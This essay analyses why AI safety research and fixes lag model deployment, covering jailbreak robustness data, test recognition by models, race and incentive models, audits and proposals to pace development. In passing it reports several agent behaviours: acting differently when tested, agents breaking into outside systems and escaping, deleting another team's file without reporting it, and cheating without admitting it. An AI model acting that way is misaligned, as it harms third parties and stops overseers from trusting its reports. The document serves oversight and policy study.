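It may also be larger. Davies (2025), a researcher on the institute's team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the testers' methods have become more sophisticated each time the defences improved. If so, testers using the methods of six months earlier might have needed more than 7 hours.

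The progress varies between models and even within one model. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours to break. The prompt-injection contests showed that more capable models are not reliably harder to attack. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much work each company puts into its defences.

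Open-weight models have improved much less, because anyone who downloads the weights can easily remove the refusals and switch off the filters. Products built on downloaded models therefore don't automatically get the improvement from 10 minutes to 7 hours, which came partly from extra layers of monitoring.

Misuse of models for hacking has proved harder to defend against than misuse for biology. The Decoder reported that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5, and that a configuration problem kept them from confirming that OpenAI's final repairs worked. OpenAI disclosed in the system card for its next model, GPT-5.6, that the institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers had help that real attackers lack, including access to the exact wording of OpenAI's policies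 and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations.

OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for such jailbreaks automatically. With the best one it found, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and none after repairs. The institute's experts still found other jailbreaks that worked, so blocking one attack is weak evidence that the next will fail.

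*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with an automated toolkit. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemistry or hacking. The toolkit found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than $300 was enough. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a jailbreak that worked in every subject, and $24 was enough for hacking alone.

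GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore secure against an unskilled attacker with a few thousand dollars, but a government expert with inside information could break it in an afternoon. Most real attackers fall between the two, and neither test measures how well the model would resist them.

The next model, GPT-6 Astra, seems to have been harder to break. Four private teams tested it, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, though OpenAI's own searches found some, which it then blocked. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that difference may come from the choice of tests. Similar tests described in the system card used prompts that automated attackers had designed to defeat earlier models, which lowers those models' scores.

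### Which lag the evidence supports

Safety is a small part of AI research, but these counts don't establish a lag in effort, because none of them includes an estimate of how much work the safety problems need. At the leading conferences, safety research is also growing much faster than the rest of the field.

The evidence on coverage is stronger, despite the crude keywords. If Strauss and colleagues had missed two-thirds of the papers on how AI influences its users, those papers would still make up only about 1% of the total. The lack of data on downstream products is more serious because it also limits what further research can find. A university could double its safety staff and still have no way to see how a base model's faults appear in other companies' products.

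Repairs clearly lag, but research is responsible for only part of the delay. In some cases, the research was finished but developers had not adopted it. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other leading developers already use defences against each one. Pickle files were likewise still common years after a safer format came out.

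## Technical reasons for the delay

Some safety work would trail deployment even if no company were in a hurry. Researchers can't test a model before it exists, for example, and nobody can try every possible attack. Other causes of the delay, such as the rules that keep outsiders from testing closed models, are easier to change.

### Faults that arrive with new abilities

Some weaknesses appear only when a model gains a new ability, so researchers can't study them properly before then. For example, hidden instructions in an email could do little damage before models could read email and send messages.

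Research on models' ability to recognise tests shows how the delay builds up. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote during a test that the text it had found might be a joke or a check on its attention. Researchers first measured this ability systematically in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) then identified two faults in earlier methods of measuring it. By then, people had been using models with some of this ability for more than two years.

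Studying small models early enough can shorten this kind of delay, because it lets researchers predict some of what larger models will do. Li and colleagues cite a study in which the ability to recognize tests grew predictably with model size across four families of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found this ability in a study of 37 open models.

Such predictions need a consistent trend, but the results of the poisoning studies conflict on whether larger models keep more or less of a planted behaviour. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in a position paper, now titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, that a rigorous study of poisoning requires training models from scratch, including a clean one for comparison. A single training run for a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

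Still, the order of events explains less of the delay than it seems to. Researchers described reward hacking and text memorisation years before products with those faults reached a mass audience. Companies can also observe new abilities in their models before release, so outside researchers could start work earlier if companies gave them access.

### One success against every attack

A developer can show that a model can write a working program by having it write one, but no number of refusals can show that the model will never help someone build a bomb, because the next input might succeed. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but gibberish sometimes works as a jailbreak.

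Attackers can also study a defence before they choose an attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to them, although the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of those defences.

Earlier research on image classifiers simplified the problem by limiting the attacker, typically to changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Researchers could then sometimes prove that no change within a set limit would alter the classifier's answer. Rando and colleagues argue that text has no comparable limit, since someone who wants a harmful answer can type anything. If the weights are open, the attacker can change the model as well. Even the limited image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

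The asymmetry matters less if developers aim to make attacks difficult rather than impossible. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist ordinary attacks better, but say that security against the worst attacks has barely improved. The AI Security Institute's results count against that last claim, because its experts still broke the later of two leading systems but needed hours rather than minutes to do it.

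Restrictions on what an agent can do avoid the problem and are easy to reuse. For example, a program that blocks outgoing mail will also work with next year's model.

### Deciding what counts as harm

A program can count how often an image classifier makes errors such as labelling a cat as guacamole, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgement. Rando and colleagues note that even people struggle with this if they aren't experts, for instance when deciding whether instructions for a bomb would work.

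Many researchers therefore have another language model judge the answers. Some of these judges count anything other than a refusal as harmful, even if the answer is useless. A judge can also miss the same harmful answers as the defence it is assessing. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and a filter blocks 90 of them. If the judge also misses the other 10, the study will report that no harmful answers got through.

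Usefulness is also hard to measure, because no fixed set of questions covers everything people do with a chatbot. Developers have a similar difficulty when they try to make a model forget a dangerous subject. They may want to remove its knowledge of biological weapons and keep its knowledge of viruses, but no exact line separates the two.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance the science choose smaller problems that they can define precisely. They also consider the objection that safety problems look harder now only because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers may be working on more important problems and also be less able to tell whether they are solving them.

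The measurement problem is less severe for agents. If an attack is supposed to make an assistant forward an email, a program can check whether the email went out. Researchers have to build a realistic imitation of the assistant's surroundings, which is expensive, but they don't have to define harm.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of real cases, recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testing will show a rate of only 1% (5% × 0.2). A developer who doesn't know how often the model recognised the tests can't correct the figure. Tests can also overstate the rate, because a model may behave badly after working out that it is in a simulation where nothing has consequences.

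Li and colleagues gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and work sessions. They asked each model several questions about every record, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling tests from real records, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The models may have relied partly on format, since agent sessions made up 44% of the real records but only 24% of the tests. But format can't explain most of the result, because a model that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score only about 0.60.

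The models in this study were asked to look for tests, which is different from noticing a test during a task and acting on it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that awareness of testing rose from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models. Removing that awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, so at least some models had behaved better because they thought they were being tested.

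The size of the rise is uncertain. Li and colleagues cite another study in which the same Claude model reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs on scheming tests. Such counts depend heavily on the test, and they miss any model that recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Researchers who have a model's weights can look in its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on this activity could distinguish tests from real use in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7. In other work that Li and colleagues cite, changing the internal signal also changed safety-related behaviour. Developers can therefore suppress this recognition and repeat the test, but outsiders who can only send text to a closed model cannot.

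### Old tests and replaced models

A fixed test becomes less informative once developers know its contents, because they can train a model to resist the attacks in it. The model will then pass whether or not it resists new ones. Attackers also change their methods. Dziemian and colleagues criticize existing security benchmarks for still using outdated attacks on old models, and they plan to repeat their prompt-injection contest every quarter with new scenarios.

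The paper's own results aged quickly. The contest took place in late 2025 or early 2026, and the most robust model in it was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. Anthropic released its successor, Opus 4.6, in February 2026, before the paper came out in March.

A review can be slow even if the reviewers see a company's private data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would automate AI research in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and METR published it on 5 November, 113 days later. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a warning that is much less useful after almost four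 months.

Rando and colleagues point out that companies update closed models without announcing it, so a team that repeats an experiment and gets a different result can't tell whether the first team made a mistake or tested a different version.

The software behind a contest and the *EvalDetectBench* software can both run new models. But Li and colleagues found that questions that revealed test recognition well in one model could do little better than chance in another. They now choose the questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the records. Reusing a method therefore saves much of the work, but researchers still have to adjust it and check that it works for each new model.

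### What outside researchers can see

Most outside researchers have the same access to a closed model as any customer, so they can't inspect its weights, its training data or the filters around it.

Even this limited testing can break a company's rules. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) looks at the obstacles to testing health chatbots in the form patients use. Terms of service and rate limits restrict large-scale automated testing, and bot-detection software can block it. Researchers can test a model more easily through its programming interface, but that version may lack the memory or safety layers of the product patients see.

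Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a review that found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Some companies suspend researchers who report flaws. A talk titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* adds that researchers without connections to the big labs worry about losing their accounts, and perhaps their chance of a job there.

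A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies not sue or penalise researchers for good-faith testing, even if the results are embarrassing. Researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid harming users.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) announced legal wording that developers could adopt. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. The safe harbour had a precedent in ordinary software, where the US Justice Department had announced four years earlier that it would no longer seek criminal charges over good-faith security research (CyberScoop).

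These proposals offer commitments that companies can sign, but researchers still have no general permission to test models. A safe harbour protects them only if the company that runs the model adopts it. In June 2026, *Testing the Black Box* said researchers had no reliable way to get permission.

A few organisations have much better access than they did a year ago. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto what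 they publish, though it can require them to remove certain kinds of information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact it and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers. Some secrecy would be necessary even without competitors, because details of a company's safeguards can also help attackers.

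Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need to see a model long before its final version. Its example was OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face earlier that year, which a test of the final model could not have caught because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, later named Apollo as one of four outside organisations.

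OpenAI has given outside assessors narrower access than an employee has. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. One critic told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported concerns that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

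These pilots focus on how developers train, test and use their own models. They offer little help to universities that want to trace a fault from a closed base model into other companies' products.

### Which delays AI can shorten

AI can help developers prove that a piece of ordinary software has a certain property, in a form that another program can check. Such proofs take people a long time to write. Unlike a test, a proof covers every input within its stated limits, so an attacker cannot find an exception within those limits, however many inputs they try.

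Nobody can prove that a chatbot will behave well, because a proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen, such as "no memory errors", and "no harmful answers" is not exact enough. But the program that stops an email assistant from sending messages is ordinary software, so developers could prove that it works. AI can therefore reduce the attacker's advantage in the code around a model sooner than in the model itself.

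AI also makes testing faster. Automated attackers such as Shade and GPT-Red already search for weaknesses without a person writing each attempt, and a developer can rerun them on each new model. Criminals can automate their searches too, although they lack a developer's access to the model's internals.

Faster research reduces the backlog only if AI speeds up safety studies more than it speeds up the development of new models. Suppose a safety study takes six months and a new model comes out every three, so that each study appears two models late. If AI doubles the speed of both, the study takes three months and a new model comes out every six weeks, so the results are still two models late. NPR describes METR's November assessment as a report on Anthropic using AI to speed up model development significantly, so model turnover is probably not becoming less of a problem.

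The problem of models recognising tests is getting worse because newer models are better at it, and AI assistance does not settle what should count as harm. Access to models has improved most, at least for the few organisations that developers invite in. Limited access is also the easiest cause of delay to reduce further, because companies can change their terms of service without any scientific advance.

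## Commercial reasons for the delay

Companies could also shorten the delay by testing their models for longer before release. But a company that holds a model back for three months loses three months of sales, and some customers may build their products on a rival's model and never switch.

If the company releases early instead, it keeps the extra income, while other people bear much of the harm from any faults. The pharmacy chain in the earlier example has to retrain and retest its chatbot, and a child may get an adult dose before anyone notices. One early release of a foundation model can pass the same fault to thousands of downstream developers, few of whom could make the upstream company pay for the repair.

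*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions, which they can justify only by steadily producing better models.

### Two companies and a release date

Suppose two companies have each finished a model and must choose between releasing it now and testing it for several more months. The table shows what each company gains, in arbitrary units.

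| | B tests for longer | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for longer | A gains 8, B gains 8 | A gains 3, B gains 10 |
| A releases early | A gains 10, B gains 3 | A gains 5, B gains 5 |

Suppose companies A and B each choose between releasing a model early and testing it for longer. If B tests for longer, A gains 10 units by releasing early and 8 by testing for longer. If B releases early, A gains 5 by also releasing early and 3 by testing for longer. A therefore gains 2 more units by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies release early and gain 5 each, although each would have gained 8 if both had tested for longer.

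Now suppose a company that releases early has to pay 4 units in compensation for the harm. Early release is then worth 6 instead of 10 if the other company tests, and 1 instead of 5 if it doesn't. Testing is worth 8 and 3 in the same two cases, so both companies test.

Any expected cost above 2 would have the same effect. If injured customers win compensation in only one case out of four, the company must pay more than 8 units each time it loses. Mills reports that President Trump and others cite civil or criminal liability as a reason to expect safe products. This argument is harder to apply to inherited faults, because a customer would have to show that the fault came from the base model rather than from someone's fine-tuning.

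The companies could also agree to wait. Each would gain 2 by breaking the agreement on a single release, but they will release many models. Suppose both keep testing until one cheats, and both release early from then on. The cheat gains 2 once and loses 3 on every later release. If a company values each release at 40% of the one before, those losses add up to 3 × (0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + …) = 2, which cancels the gain. If it values later releases more than that, it does better by keeping the agreement. The agreement works only if each company can tell whether the other did the tests.

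An agreement would stop the companies from hurting each other, but it might not protect their customers. The table leaves out harm to anyone else, and a company with no rivals could still release too early if it did not have to pay for that harm.

### A race with one winner

The best-known mathematical model of this problem describes a race to build the first very powerful AI. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.

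The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to each other.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it wins one race in n, and when it does, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

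s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table uses these formulas with μ = 2, which means that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster, no information | Disaster, own capability known | Disaster, all capabilities known |
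|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, and so does more enmity between them. Surprisingly, information about capability also raises the risk. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. When enmity (e) is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety.

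These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has only one race, one winner and one kind of harm. Real companies release new AI systems every few months, and most faults fall far short of a disaster. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, so a team's only benefit from safety is a lower risk of disaster. In practice, some safety work improves the product. For example, few businesses want an agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email. Armstrong and colleagues list other refinements they left out, such as teams with different levels of enmity and a race that unfolds gradually.

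The link between a company's lead and its caution is more useful here than the percentages, because readers can compare it with how companies actually behave.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A current tester called the push "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

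*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the account rests on eight people familiar with the matter, and it describes the cuts as taking place amid competition. When a reporter later asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. That policy doesn't settle whether testers had enough time to look for those risks. OpenAI had updated the framework in the week after the story, and *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

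The number of days is also an imperfect measure of how much testing a company does. Automated attackers can run on thousands of processors at once, so a week of testing in 2025 could include more attempts than a month in 2023. But some tests can't be sped up like this. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, and says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A shorter testing period therefore mainly cuts the slow work that people have to do.

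An executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day window in which US security agencies can examine the models most capable of hacking before release. Companies take part voluntarily, and the government cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Under its policy, Anthropic also asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. The reports come out every three to six months rather than with each model, so a model can be on sale before anyone outside has reviewed the report that covers it. METR's review of one section of such a report, described earlier, came out almost four months after the date it covered.

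### A promise that depends on rivals

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as the think tank GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A promise like this is meant to hold regardless of what rivals do. In the two-company example, Anthropic would have kept testing even if that left it with 3 units.

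The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced this promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own because of a "collective action problem". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

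An appendix describes two cases in which Anthropic would still delay. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into a single year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
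- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

The appendix contains no promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to release early is greatest. In the example, Anthropic will test for longer if it has no rival or if its rival is also testing. If the rival releases early, Anthropic is free to do the same and gain 5 instead of 3.

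Whether this policy is sensible depends on how much good a careful company does by staying at the front. In a post published with the new version, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. That is some evidence of influence. But every company can use the same argument, and each is likely to see itself as the careful one. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones pull ahead, had not yet arisen.

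Competition was only part of the explanation. The post also says that the old capability thresholds proved ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge but no one could show that the risk was high. It adds that some of the stricter safeguards may be impossible for one company alone, and cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of protection against theft of model weights "currently not possible".

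Anthropic managed the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 against chemical and biological misuse alone and at reasonable cost. So the company kept its promise during that period, then changed it before keeping it became expensive.

The new policy makes competitive pressure easier to see. If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with its rivals, its risk report must explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and an oversight trust must approve the report. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

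### Use before release

Delaying release would not protect anyone from a model that is already running inside the company. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, October 2026) reports on a briefing by GovAI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning. Chan said that models inside the labs often hadn't been through much safety testing and were running without internal safeguards. Chan thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents but did not say which.

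OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said the Claude models that hacked three companies during testing were running without the public versions' safety monitoring and classifiers.

Testers have good reason to turn off refusals when measuring a model's hacking ability, because a model that refuses to try reveals little about what it can do. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which doesn't have to interfere with the model's work. OpenAI monitored its test, but the monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing.

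These incidents closely fit the incentive argument, because the developers gained information about their models while other companies were hacked. The incidents also make published safety tests less informative, because a test of the public version with its safeguards on does not measure the safety of the version employees use.

### Companies that held back

Some companies delay despite competition. OpenAI paused training in September 2026, for the second time in three months, after another escape by its agents. However, it paused only after something had gone wrong, when continuing would also have been costly.

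In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic wanted them to be able to secure their software before any public release. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The race model would predict this of a company with a lead. If no rival could offer customers a similar model, waiting two months cost Anthropic relatively little. The case shows that a company can delay a valuable product for the sake of safety, but it is weak evidence of what that company would do if a competitor were only a week behind.

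Differences between products suggest that companies under similar pressure make different choices. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent clearing space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

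The table combines rates from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
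| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Competition alone can't explain a gap that large, because all four companies compete for many of the same customers. A company's general attitude to safety can't explain it either, because the rates for Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

Companies have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, though, because customers dislike it too. A business that pays an agent to fix a program wants the program fixed, so a company that reduces cheating can sell more. The test is weaker evidence about faults whose victims are not customers. Gray Swan also tests safeguards against help with biological weapons, where most of the victims would be outsiders. The gap between two of the same models is smaller on that test. Single attempts to get past the safeguards succeeded 2.9% of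 the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon.

A low rate in one test doesn't mean a company has solved the problem. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Gray Swan is also not fully independent, since it has done security testing for Anthropic, one of the companies it ranks.

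### Audits under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, while the later White House statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. The Accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed to deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

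| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

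The companies have to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Models change quickly. Gray Swan's tracker has reports dated 10 to 18 November on five new models from Google and OpenAI alone. An auditor who spent 30 days on each, one after another, would need five months.

Audits could still help the two companies in the example trust each other. A company may be willing to test for longer if it knows its rival is doing the same, and an auditor can confirm this without revealing the rival's secrets. Anthropic has also promised to match its competitors' safeguards, but only if it has strong evidence of what they are. The race model's result about the danger of information does not apply here, because it concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not their precautions.

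But an audit doesn't change the gains in the table unless a company loses something by failing it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Bogen would add measurement standards, a way to notify affected outsiders of failed checks, a duty to fix the faults, and a clear division of responsibility. The White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A penalty for failing an audit would work like the liability cost in the example if it were large enough and companies expected to pay it.

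Auditors also need to be free to report unfavorable findings. An auditor that earns most of its income from AI companies has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's policy says its outside reviewers should not depend entirely on such companies for their revenue, reputation and success.

Even strict audits of the six companies would miss much of the open-model ecosystem. Alibaba, whose Qwen models have more derivatives than any others, has not signed the Accord. An audit of an open model from one of the six would also not cover versions that other developers fine-tune from it.

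## Should release wait for safety research?

Audits can confirm that a company tested its model, but someone still has to decide how long release should wait for the results. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts with the backing of some 30 countries, calls this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Rules that governments make before they have good evidence of a danger may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may let the harm happen first.

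The dilemma is worse for AI than for slower technologies, because a model can gain a new ability within months. One way to ease it is to agree in advance on measures that take effect when a warning sign appears. Another is to require evidence of safety before release, so that a lack of evidence counts against release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has shifted his position as the evidence changed. He at first favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results, because rules written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. By June 2026 he wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he called on the whole industry to slow down.

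### Slowing development to gain time

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" AI development. They wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to show the faults that worry researchers, whereas today's models do show them. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they gained a year or two before models reach critical abilities and spent it on safety research. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

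The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed specific rules. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer four options:

- a temporary ban on making the most advanced models more capable, including models a company has not released
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research
- a rule that only models whose training ended at least nine months ago may help with AI research
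- a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which outside assessors would enforce

Under the minimum shares, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety research. An auditor then wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company that passed off capability research as safety research would be giving it to its rivals.

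Lifland and colleagues consider the risk ceiling the best option but the hardest to apply, because estimates of risk are subjective. The ceiling is also less strict than it looks, because a company that stayed exactly at 1% a month would run a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²).

A fixed waiting period is simpler. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a fingerprint of each new version's weights with an auditor. For the next 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, employees could use that version only for safety tests. Training could continue during the wait, because pausing it would give developers a reason to save fewer versions for testing.

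Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. These waits would slow progress only a little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate when AI would far exceed human ability. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed that point by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would continue using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

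Four months is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Limits on computing power might gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would gain a year. They think even this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up stronger rules.

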